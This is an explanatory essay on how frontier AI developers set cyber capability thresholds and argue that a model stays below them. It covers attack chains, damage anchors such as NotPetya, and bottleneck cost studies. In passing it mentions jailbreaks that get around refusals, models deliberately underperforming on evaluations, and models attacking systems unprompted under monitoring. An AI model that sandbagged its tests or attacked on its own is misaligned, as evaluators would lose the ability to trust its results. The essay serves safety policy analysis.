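# Cyber capability thresholds for frontier AI models and the argument that a model stays below them

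## What cyber thresholds and inability arguments are

A cyber capability threshold is a level of skill in computer attack at which an AI developer commits to further assessment or protection. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set these thresholds for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Until early 2026, they mostly justified releasing a model by arguing that it was safe because it could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. Judging one requires a rough understanding of how computer attacks proceed and who carries them out.

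### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose a criminal wants to extort a mid-sized freight company. The criminal first studies the company's staff directory, the job adverts that name its software, and the machines it exposes to the internet. One of those machines is a remote-login server running an old version of its software, which has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the designers meant to prevent. The criminal gets an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and bundles it with a malicious program. The criminal sends the bundle to the server, where the exploit runs and lets the criminal in. The malicious program installs itself so that it restarts after a reboot, then contacts a machine the criminal controls and waits for instructions. Through that channel, the criminal reaches the company's file servers, encrypts its records and demands payment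 for the key.

Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain, or sometimes a kill chain. The version most of them know comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin and has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the bundle), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, here the encryption and the ransom demand. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses this version as the basis for Google DeepMind's testing. Real attacks don't always follow the full list. A criminal with a stolen password, for example, can skip the exploit. But an attacker who fails at any stage the attack does need gets nothing, so a model's help with one stage can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether that stage was holding the attacker up.

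The criminal attacked the freight company through a known flaw. The software's maker had already published a patch, but nobody had installed it. If the server had been up to date, the criminal might have needed a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. Finding one can take months of expert research, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, and the need for such work has long limited the more complex attacks to people with plenty of money and skill. Developers' policies therefore often mention zero-days. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker for its thresholds.

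### Who attacks, and what a model could add

An exploit's value depends on the attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) ranks attackers in seven tiers, from someone with no technical skill to a well-funded state.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | Someone with no technical, coding or security skill, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
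| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skill but little or none in security, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years of professional experience, or a less skilled hacker for hire | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | A specialist with 3–10 years of experience | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | Ranks between the practitioner and the state teams | – |
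| Moderately resourced state | A state team or commercial intrusion company with many specialists | $1–10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced state | A state team with expertise in every part of the field and tools of its own making | $10 million to $1 billion, and years |

The four levels from novice to practitioner all have the same budget, so they differ almost entirely in skill. A knowledgeable and patient AI assistant might plausibly close that gap. It is much less obvious what the same assistant would do for a state team that already employs specialists in every part of the field.

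Uplift is the improvement in what an attacker can do with a model over what the same attacker can do without it. An attacker without the model still has search engines and ordinary hacking tools, so a model that only repeats a public tutorial provides very little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

Uplift can take three forms: more skill for a novice, more speed for an expert, and more simultaneous targets for a group. In the freight company example, a disgruntled clerk who could never have written the exploit gets a working one from the model, along with help when it fails the first time. An expert who could have done the whole job alone in six weeks finishes it in three days. A gang that had enough people to attack only one company at a time attacks two hundred at once, because copies of the model do the work that people used to do.

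Researchers define uplift differently. Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which covers both speed and scale. Goemans and colleagues define uplift more narrowly, counting it only when an attacker reaches the equivalent of a higher tier. Taken literally, that definition excludes an expert who works ten times faster with a model but stays in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a fuller account that would also count larger and more frequent attacks. The definition matters because a trial in which novices gain nothing from a model is weak evidence about what an expert would gain from it, and weaker still about what a gang could do with a thousand copies of it.

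### What a threshold does

Thresholds are part of a frontier safety framework (the Frontier Model Forum calls it a frontier AI framework), which is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. In it, the developer names the risks it is concerned about, sets thresholds, explains how it will assess its models against them, and specifies the protections required if a model reaches one. By February 2026, every member of the Forum had published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

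A developer could tie its threshold to something other than capability. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure, but more computing power does not always bring more danger. The risk itself is what people ultimately care about, but nobody can yet reliably estimate, for example, the yearly chance of an attack above some size. A developer can also choose a specific outcome, such as a break-in at a well-protected corporate network, and ask how much closer the model brings attackers to it. The Forum describes capability thresholds as the most common choice for cyber risk because they track danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk, though it admits that they are still hard to measure.

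A developer generally sets a capability threshold by describing, in a sentence or two, an ability that would worry it. Before releasing a model, it tests the model's abilities, ideally with safeguards switched off and good tools attached. Staff then judge whether the results show the ability described. If they decide that the results do, the developer must put the protections attached to that threshold in place before release; otherwise, it can release the model without them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

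The weak step in an inability argument is the judgement that a model's test scores place it below the threshold, because the threshold describes what a model can do in the real world, which the scores don't measure directly. Most of the relevant scores come from two kinds of test.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a prepared system to recover a hidden string, the "flag". A computer can grade the task instantly by checking the string. Unlike a real attacker, however, the model gets instructions on what to look for.

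A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-stage attack, such as breaking into one machine and then moving to others. This is closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle is, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the model may face no defenders.

### Safety cases, weak models and guarded models

A test score does not show by itself that a release is safe. The usual way to connect the two is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now also use it in aviation and for self-driving cars.

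*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objective, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who will have access to it and under what conditions. The objective is the safety standard the system must meet. The arguments explain why the system meets that standard, and the evidence supports the arguments. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. A list of completed tests is not enough, because the developer must also explain why those tests would have caught the danger.

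This makes a safety case more demanding than compliance with a framework. A framework covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. A developer can follow its own framework fully and still have no safety case if it has never shown that models below its thresholds are safe enough to release. The benefit of the extra work is uncertain. Critics argue that safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners believe it does.

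A safety case can use quite different kinds of argument. Suppose a visitor with small children asks two neighbors whether their dogs are safe. One has a six-week-old puppy and makes an inability argument: it could not hurt anyone, even with the gate open. The other has a full-grown mastiff and makes a safeguards argument: the dog wears a muzzle, the gate has a lock, and only he has the key. The visitor can check the first claim just by looking at the puppy. To check the second, she has to inspect the muzzle and the lock, judge the owner's habits, and consider what would happen if a delivery driver propped the gate open. The inability argument is far simpler, but it stops being valid as the puppy grows.

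The inability argument is that a model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The safeguards argument is that a capable model is safe because refusals, monitoring, limits on access and security keep misuse acceptably low. Goemans and colleagues, who call the second argument "control", built their template around inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood of the available arguments. Another advantage of the inability argument is that it doesn't depend on refusals, which users regularly get around with prompts called jailbreaks. But anything that makes the model more capable than it was when tested can weaken the argument. After release, users may attach better tools, write better prompts or train the model further, so the developer has to show that the model would still be too weak with all of these improvements.

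The argument also gets weaker as models improve, well before any model reaches a threshold. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives several reasons. As scores approach the threshold, small errors in the test start to matter, as does whether the developer put the threshold in the right place and whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Developers then need to argue from safeguards too. Even then, the Institute expects an argument from safeguards against human misuse to include the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally.

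### Why the question changed

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. Test results from the period were consistent with this. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 11 of 50 CTF-style challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the AI of the day mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. Even then, this was the kind of help that a test built around novices is least likely to detect.

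OpenAI described its position in similar terms in April 2025. It wrote in the *Preparedness Framework* that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy, but that it expected to lose this basis for confidence soon.

It ended within a year. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed a model called Astra at Critical, the highest level in its framework. In plain terms, OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later. *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release by citing training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can catch it misbehaving,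 and evidence that it stays within the limits people set for it. Part of this work addresses the danger that a model attacks someone without any malicious user asking it to, which Goemans and colleagues had left to future research as speculative.

Like Astra, GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical. OpenAI released it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI built the model to find and exploit security flaws, so an inability argument for it would make no sense.

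## Deciding how much harm counts as catastrophic

A developer sets a cyber threshold to identify models that could help cause very serious harm, so it first has to decide how serious the harm must be. If one company losing a week's work is enough, nearly any competent coding model is a worry. A developer that counts only harm on the scale of halting a national economy could honestly place a model below the threshold while criminals used it to do billions of dollars of damage.

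Published thresholds for catastrophic harm differ widely. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, and later amendments moved the law closer to California's. Even if "hundreds of billions" is read as $200 billion, the lowest plausible figure, OpenAI's dollar threshold is 200 times either state's. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also cover smaller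 harms.

A threshold of $1 billion in damage is hard to judge on its own, so developers compare it with severity anchors, which are past incidents whose damage has been measured. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies work out their worst cases partly from precedents such as NotPetya and the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

### NotPetya and its ten billion dollars

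NotPetya was a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian organisations. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, describe how the attackers got in through the small Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80% of the country's businesses. They reportedly stole an employee's password, exploited a server that nobody had updated in four years, and hid backdoors in the program's updates, which customers then installed.

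From there the program spread without human help, using two borrowed tools. EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, which the US National Security Agency had kept secret for five years until hackers leaked it in April 2017. Mimikatz, which a French researcher had written as a demonstration, pulls passwords out of a computer's memory. NotPetya used EternalBlue to enter an unpatched machine, collected the passwords there with Mimikatz, and used them to log in to machines that did have the patch. It then encrypted the data and displayed a fake ransom demand, but victims could not get their data back. Microsoft had already issued patches for EternalBlue's flaw for many systems, so the usual example of a catastrophic cyberattack did not rely on a zero-day in Windows.

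The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Within minutes the malware was spreading through its global network, and 17 of its 76 port terminals stopped working. The malware wiped all but one of the company's roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that determine which users can access which systems. The one in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken that office offline. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and estimated its loss at $250–300 million, which its own staff reportedly thought was low.

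FedEx reported $400 million in costs and the food company Mondelez about $180 million. Estimates of the drug maker Merck's loss vary by source and date. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, use $670 million for 2017, Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million, and Bateman (2020), in *Does Your Cyber Insurance Cover a State-Sponsored Attack?*, gives $1.3 billion. SupplyChainBrain reported that most of Merck's 30 insurers and reinsurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. Merck sued, and the two sides settled a $1.4 billion claim by January 2024, according to Paganini (2024), in *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages*. Truckers also had uncompensated losses, which the head of one American trucking association put in the tens of millions of dollars from the Maersk shutdown alone.

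The commonly cited $10 billion total for NotPetya losses comes from a White House assessment, which EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023) reports as "more than" that amount. The Express Tribune reported an early estimate of only $850 million from Cyence, a firm that models cyber losses. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher at the University of Kent, considers the White House figure the most credible available, but he writes in *Rewriting History* (2026) that it became the standard partly because the popular press kept repeating it.

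Two attempts to reconstruct the total losses from NotPetya give quite different answers. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer added up the losses he could trace to particular victims and got $4.9 billion: about $1.7 billion for Merck, $1 billion for FedEx, $300 million for Maersk, up to $560 million for Ukraine, and $1.3 billion for several others. He assumes that the many victims who published no figure lost little. The Ukrainian figure is also uncertain. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces it to a finance minister's "boldest assumption" of 0.5% of GDP.

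Crosignani and colleagues instead studied the victims' customers. They identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported losses of $1.8 billion, and 233 firms that bought from them. They compared those customers, before and after the attack, with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped it. The customers' yearly profits fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their assets, which the researchers conservatively convert into $7.3 billion. Customers with five or more suppliers in the affected industry showed no drop. Adding the $1.8 billion in direct losses brings the total to $9.1 billion, which excludes firms in Ukraine and Russia and bodies such as hospitals and government agencies.

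So $10 billion looks about right if customers' lost profits count, and perhaps double what it should be if they don't. Some of those profits probably went to competitors, in which case the world as a whole lost less than the customers did.

### Other incidents, and one that has not happened

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that also used EternalBlue, spread in May 2017 at up to 10,000 computers an hour and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Steinberg and colleagues put the losses at about $4 billion, while BetaNews' *How large would the financial losses get* puts them at more than $8 billion. Johansmeyer names Cyence as the source behind press reports of WannaCry's cost, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of two.

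In February 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American insurers and medical providers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, reported about $3.1 billion in costs for that year, excluding what hospitals and pharmacies lost while payments stopped. In an interview with War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer estimated that this attack and three other recent events cost $8–10 billion combined, so the full cost of the Change Healthcare attack is unlikely to be much above the mid-single-digit billions.

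The most transparent estimate is for the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Computer Weekly reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6–2.1 billion, and warned that it might rise. *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) gives the cost as about $2.5 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains that the estimate includes lost business, incident response, rebuilding and supply-chain losses. Production stopped for five weeks, and the attack affected about 5,000 organisations.

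There is no comparable incident for a power grid. Hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015, but *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) finds that neither this nor any other well-known attack on energy infrastructure caused lasting disruption. The large cost estimates come from a 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, in which an attack leaves 93 million Americans without power and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer compares this with the North American blackout of 2003, which affected some 50 million people and cost under $10 billion. Per person affected, even the scenario's lowest estimate is about 13 times the cost of the real blackout. A longer outage could explain some of that gap, but nobody has observed one at this scale.

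The table compares each estimate with the dollar thresholds, taking OpenAI's to be $200 billion. Amounts are not adjusted for inflation, except in the last row.

| Event | Damage estimate | Who estimated it | Multiple of the $1 billion line (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Share of OpenAI's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion; other estimates from $0.85 billion | White House; Cyence for the low figure | 10 | 5% |
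| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion to over $8 billion | Cyence and press reports | 4 to over 8 | 2–4% |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion, owner's costs only | UnitedHealth | 3 | 1.5% |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion (range roughly $2.1–2.8 billion) | Cyber Monitoring Centre | 2.5 | 1% |
| Grid attack, scenario only | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Lloyd's and Cambridge | 243 to over 1,000 | 120% to over 500% |
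| All cyber catastrophes since 1998 | About $350 billion, adjusted for inflation | Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) | Not a single incident | 175% |

All four real incidents exceed the states' dollar threshold, but none comes near OpenAI's, which only the hypothetical blackout would cross on its own. Reaching $200 billion would take 20 incidents as costly as NotPetya or 80 as costly as the Jaguar Land Rover attack. Even the most expensive event in Johansmeyer's ranking for The Loop, the 2004 email worm MyDoom, cost $66.6 billion, adjusted for inflation, which is a third of that amount.

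Under the state laws, both SB 53 and the RAISE Act as passed, a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage counts as a catastrophe only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight or intervention. An attack like NotPetya in which Russian officers used a model as an assistant would fall outside that definition, however much it cost. SB 53 also refers to damage to or loss of *property*, so a court might not count lost production, which made up much of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

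### How far past damage can guide the line

Almost all the long-run totals depend on one researcher, Johansmeyer, who argues that people exaggerate cyber risk. He reports collecting 93 estimates for 24 events from 20 sources, several of them popular lists of "worst viruses". For ten of the events he had only one figure, or several identical ones. He discarded outliers by judgement. Another researcher could reasonably reach a different total.

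The estimates also mix direct and indirect loss in different proportions. More than half of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack was expected to fall on the carmaker itself, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*. In the NotPetya study, the victims' customers lost four times as much as the victims. If a developer counted only direct loss, the two incidents would be much closer in size, and Jaguar Land Rover's loss would only narrowly exceed $1 billion.

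A fixed dollar threshold also doesn't account for the size of the economy that bears the loss. Johansmeyer cites a proposal by the insurance scholars Martin Eling, Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco to treat a cyber loss as significant at 0.2–2% of GDP. Only two events since 1998, MyDoom and the SoBig worm of 2003, caused that much damage relative to US GDP. NotPetya may have reached that level in Ukraine, where it cost about half a billion dollars on the minister's boldest assumption. An attack could therefore be grave for a small country and still fall below every threshold in the table.

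Deaths are even harder to measure than financial losses. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, and NotPetya left Merck unable to supply some vaccines. A patient whose operation is postponed may die months later of the illness it would have treated, and no one can say with confidence whether the delay caused the death. An investigator might find it easier to add up invoices than to show that malware caused each death, so a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths could be harder to apply than one in dollars, even though it sounds firmer.

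Johansmeyer thinks the insurance industry's scenarios for unprecedented cyber disasters have lost touch with history, since no cyber incident has yet cost more than $40 billion before adjusting for inflation. The modelling does extrapolate a long way from few data. But a shortage of skill has been one of the things holding attackers back, and a capable model might supply that skill, so past losses are weaker evidence of what attackers could do with such a model. OpenAI's criteria also cover harms without precedent. It tracks a danger only if the outcome would be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of 2021. A repeat of NotPetya would fail this test if another state carried it out but pass if a disgruntled clerk did, though at $10 billion the damage would still fall far short of OpenAI's severity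 threshold.

The hardest problem for the method, I would argue on the evidence of these catalogues, is many small harms adding up.

Johansmeyer's list leaves out events below $800 million and attacks on a single victim, however costly. That is sensible for a history of catastrophes, but it excludes the ordinary extortion cases that a model could multiply. If a gang's attacks cost freight companies $5 million each, 200 attacks would cost $1 billion and 40,000 would cost $200 billion, yet no single victim's loss would make the list. The losses in "Bashe", a modelled ransomware outbreak, are also spread across many victims. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* puts its cost at almost $200 billion across 600,000 businesses, or about $330,000 each.

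Whether such a sum counts depends on the wording. SB 53 requires a single incident, so 200 separate break-ins probably don't qualify, though one worm that hits 200 companies might. OpenAI's definition has no such limit, and its High threshold for cybersecurity explicitly covers a growing volume of existing attacks. But OpenAI also requires the harm to be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which fits one large attack better than a slow rise in extortion. The Frontier Model Forum lists the choice between cumulative uplift and a single attacker's large attack as an open question. Developers who leave the question open will tend to underestimate the scale of operations, because each attack looks tolerable on its own.

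Even so, a rough anchor is much better than none. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and without a figure or an example, two careful readers could differ a hundredfold on how much harm that means. Once a developer says "twenty NotPetyas", outsiders can ask why one NotPetya is not enough. Errors in the damage estimates also matter less than they appear to. WannaCry falls between the state thresholds and OpenAI's whether it cost $4 billion or $8 billion. An anchor fails when the estimates for an attack fall on both sides of a threshold, as they do for NotPetya. The US government called it the most destructive cyberattack in history, but Cyence's early estimate of $850 million would put it below the $1 billion threshold.

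The harm threshold also determines which attackers a developer has to worry about. If it is $1 billion, one well-placed intrusion at a large manufacturer is enough to reach it, so help for a single skilled criminal matters. If it is $200 billion, the plausible routes are a very large number of attacks or a long infrastructure failure, and most help for individual novices no longer matters unless their attacks add up. A separate estimate of expected loss covers how likely each route is.

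None of these anchors measures what AI adds. As of December 2026, no attack from that year involving AI appears to have a damage estimate as credible as the one for Jaguar Land Rover. Johansmeyer's catalogue runs to 2025, and its most recent event dates from 2024. Any early figure for a newer attack would deserve caution, because the accepted cost of NotPetya is now more than ten times Cyence's first estimate.

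## Finding the attack stages where AI help matters most

The cost of NotPetya shows how much damage an attack can do, but not how much a model would have helped the attackers. They already had a leaked exploit and a free password tool, so a model good at writing exploits might have helped them very little. To find where AI help would matter most, developers split attacks into stages and look for bottlenecks, which are stages that limit the whole attack because they are expensive, difficult or require rare skills.

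### A worked example

Take the attack on the freight company again, this time with invented numbers. The criminal has a 0.9 chance of working out which machine to attack, a 0.8 chance of getting a malicious file to it, a 0.1 chance of making the exploit work, and a 0.7 chance of encrypting the records before anyone notices. Each figure assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. The attack needs all four, so its chance of success is their product:

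0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0504, or about 5%.

If a model raises the chance of a working exploit from 0.1 to 0.5, the attack's chance of success rises from about 5% to about 25%. If the model instead makes the criminal perfect at choosing the machine, it rises only to 5.6%. In general, raising a stage's chance of success from *p* to *q* multiplies the whole attack's chance by *q*/*p*. Help with the exploit can therefore make the attack up to ten times as likely to succeed, while help with choosing the machine can raise its chance by at most 11%.

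Even a model that made the criminal perfect at every stage except the exploit would only raise the attack's chance of success to 10%. Bottlenecks are therefore attractive for an inability argument, because the developer would only have to show that its model is bad at one stage the attacker needs, rather than at hacking in general.

### How Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with costs rather than probabilities. They argue that the main danger of AI is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a chosen basket of goods. Their basket contains attacks, and they ask how far AI lowers the cost of each.

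To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with Google's records of real breaches. Attackers had tried to use AI at every stage of an attack, often for fairly ordinary work such as looking up published vulnerabilities, adding encryption to malicious code, polishing fraudulent business emails and searching large collections of files for sensitive documents. These attempts show what attackers wanted help with, but not necessarily whether AI helped them.

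The researchers then chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing, which tricks people into opening a file or giving up a password
- malware, including ransomware and worms
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
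- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

Next, they split the attacks into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's chain. For more detail they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and the techniques used to reach them. For example, it lists emails with malicious attachments under the goal of "initial access". Testers need this detail because they can check whether a model writes a convincing email but can't test it on "delivery" in general. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats Attack* (2021) describes a newer scheme, the Unified Kill Chain, which combines Lockheed Martin's chain with ATT&CK.

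To estimate the cost of each stage, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya and the Equifax data breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work each stage would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI. Seven of the attacks received estimates from two experts, and the other six received estimates from one expert and comments from a second. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

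| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |

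Weaponization, or building the malicious bundle, stands out because it takes about five months of one expert's time. The large figure for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that spread through a company's software updates. In the large data breaches, the effort was spread more evenly across the stages.

The 10% cutoff is generous, since seven equal stages would take 14% each. The imagined attacker is a Google professional, so the table shows how a skilled person's time is divided but not which stages would stop a novice. For someone who could never write the exploit, no number of days in the weaponization row would be correct.

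That difference changes how much AI help is worth, because costs add across stages while probabilities multiply. If a model made weaponization free, the average attack would still cost about 64% as much as before, so an expert with a fixed budget could carry out roughly 1.6 times as many attacks. Making reconnaissance free as well would raise that to 2.2 times. Both gains are useful but much smaller than the tenfold improvement available to the criminal who was stuck on the exploit.

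The last steps of the method are to ask which of these costs AI could cut and to build tests for those stages. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They would combine these measures into a "cost differential score", but their published results include only success rates and a chart of possible savings. Estimating attack costs from test results therefore still depends on judgement.

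### What the tests found, and how fast they aged

The test set contained 50 challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models could not have seen the answers in training. For each attempt, the model received a goal and a description of the environment, and could run up to 30 commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 11 of the challenges. It did best on operational security (staying hidden), where 40% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often mistyped commands or used options that don't exist, and when a standard approach failed, it tended to keep trying small variations.

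Rodriguez and colleagues associate staying hidden mainly with installation and with command and control, the two stages that took the smallest average shares of an attack's days of work in their survey. By that measure, the model's best skill, staying hidden, hardly mattered, but the measure leaves out the risk that an attacker who hides badly can lose the whole operation. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) similarly argue in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that existing tests often neglect evasion and long-term access to a compromised system, where AI could be especially effective.

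Later models solved many more of the hard challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one of the 12. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, says Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6, along with 7 of the 8 easy challenges and 14 of the 28 medium ones. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the hard challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The scores are not perfectly comparable, because Google changed the tools. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution.

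Google DeepMind had expected the single-stage challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones, each requiring a full attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google therefore concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold, a lower level meant to warn that a capability threshold may be near, but not the capability threshold itself. It reached the same conclusion about the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

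In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model built for software engineering and cybersecurity, and initially offered it only to selected defenders. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of exploiting them, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). These tests differ from the 2025 set, but a model with such scores is probably not stuck at the stages where Gemini 2.0 Flash failed.

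### When one bottleneck goes, another appears

If the criminal's chance of a working exploit rises to 0.95, the attack succeeds about 48% of the time, and encrypting the records unnoticed becomes the hardest stage. The experts' estimates suggest that real attacks follow a similar pattern. The experts identified 34 bottlenecks across 13 attacks, between two and three per attack, so removing one usually leaves at least one more.

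This limits what help at any one stage can achieve, which might reassure a developer. But new models tend to improve at several stages together, so the next release may remove the next bottleneck too. Carbon's scores suggest that the bottleneck may be shifting from finding flaws to exploiting them, although the scores could also differ because one test is harder.

A threshold tied to one named stage can therefore go out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that bottlenecks will move and plan to keep updating their attacks, cost estimates and tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators name both the bottleneck a model weakens and the human work and physical constraints that remain. An outsider can then check whether a later model has removed those too.

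### Stage scores do not simply multiply

The multiplication in the worked example is valid only if each chance is measured on attacks that have already passed the earlier stages. Test scores are usually averages over unrelated puzzles, and multiplying those can give a result far from the true figure. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, and an attacker passes each of two stages there 90% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and the attacker passes each stage 10% of the time. The average for each stage is 50%, which suggests that 25% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 41%, because an attacker who passes one stage is probably facing a weak company and is likely to pass the other too. Multiplying averages can also overestimate success, for instance when a clumsy exploit alerts the defenders and makes every later stage harder.

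Attackers can also try again. Simple stage models, such as the one in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), assume that stages come in order and each must succeed before the next begins. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models an attacker who can lose a foothold and work to regain it. In that model, changing the defences at individual steps affected the attacker's overall success, sometimes in unexpected ways. In the freight company example, ten independent and unnoticed tries at the exploit would raise its chance of success from 10% to 65%, and the chance of the whole attack to 33%. This is a bigger gain than the AI model provided by raising the exploit's chance to 50%, and the attacker only has to repeat easy attempts, without improving them.

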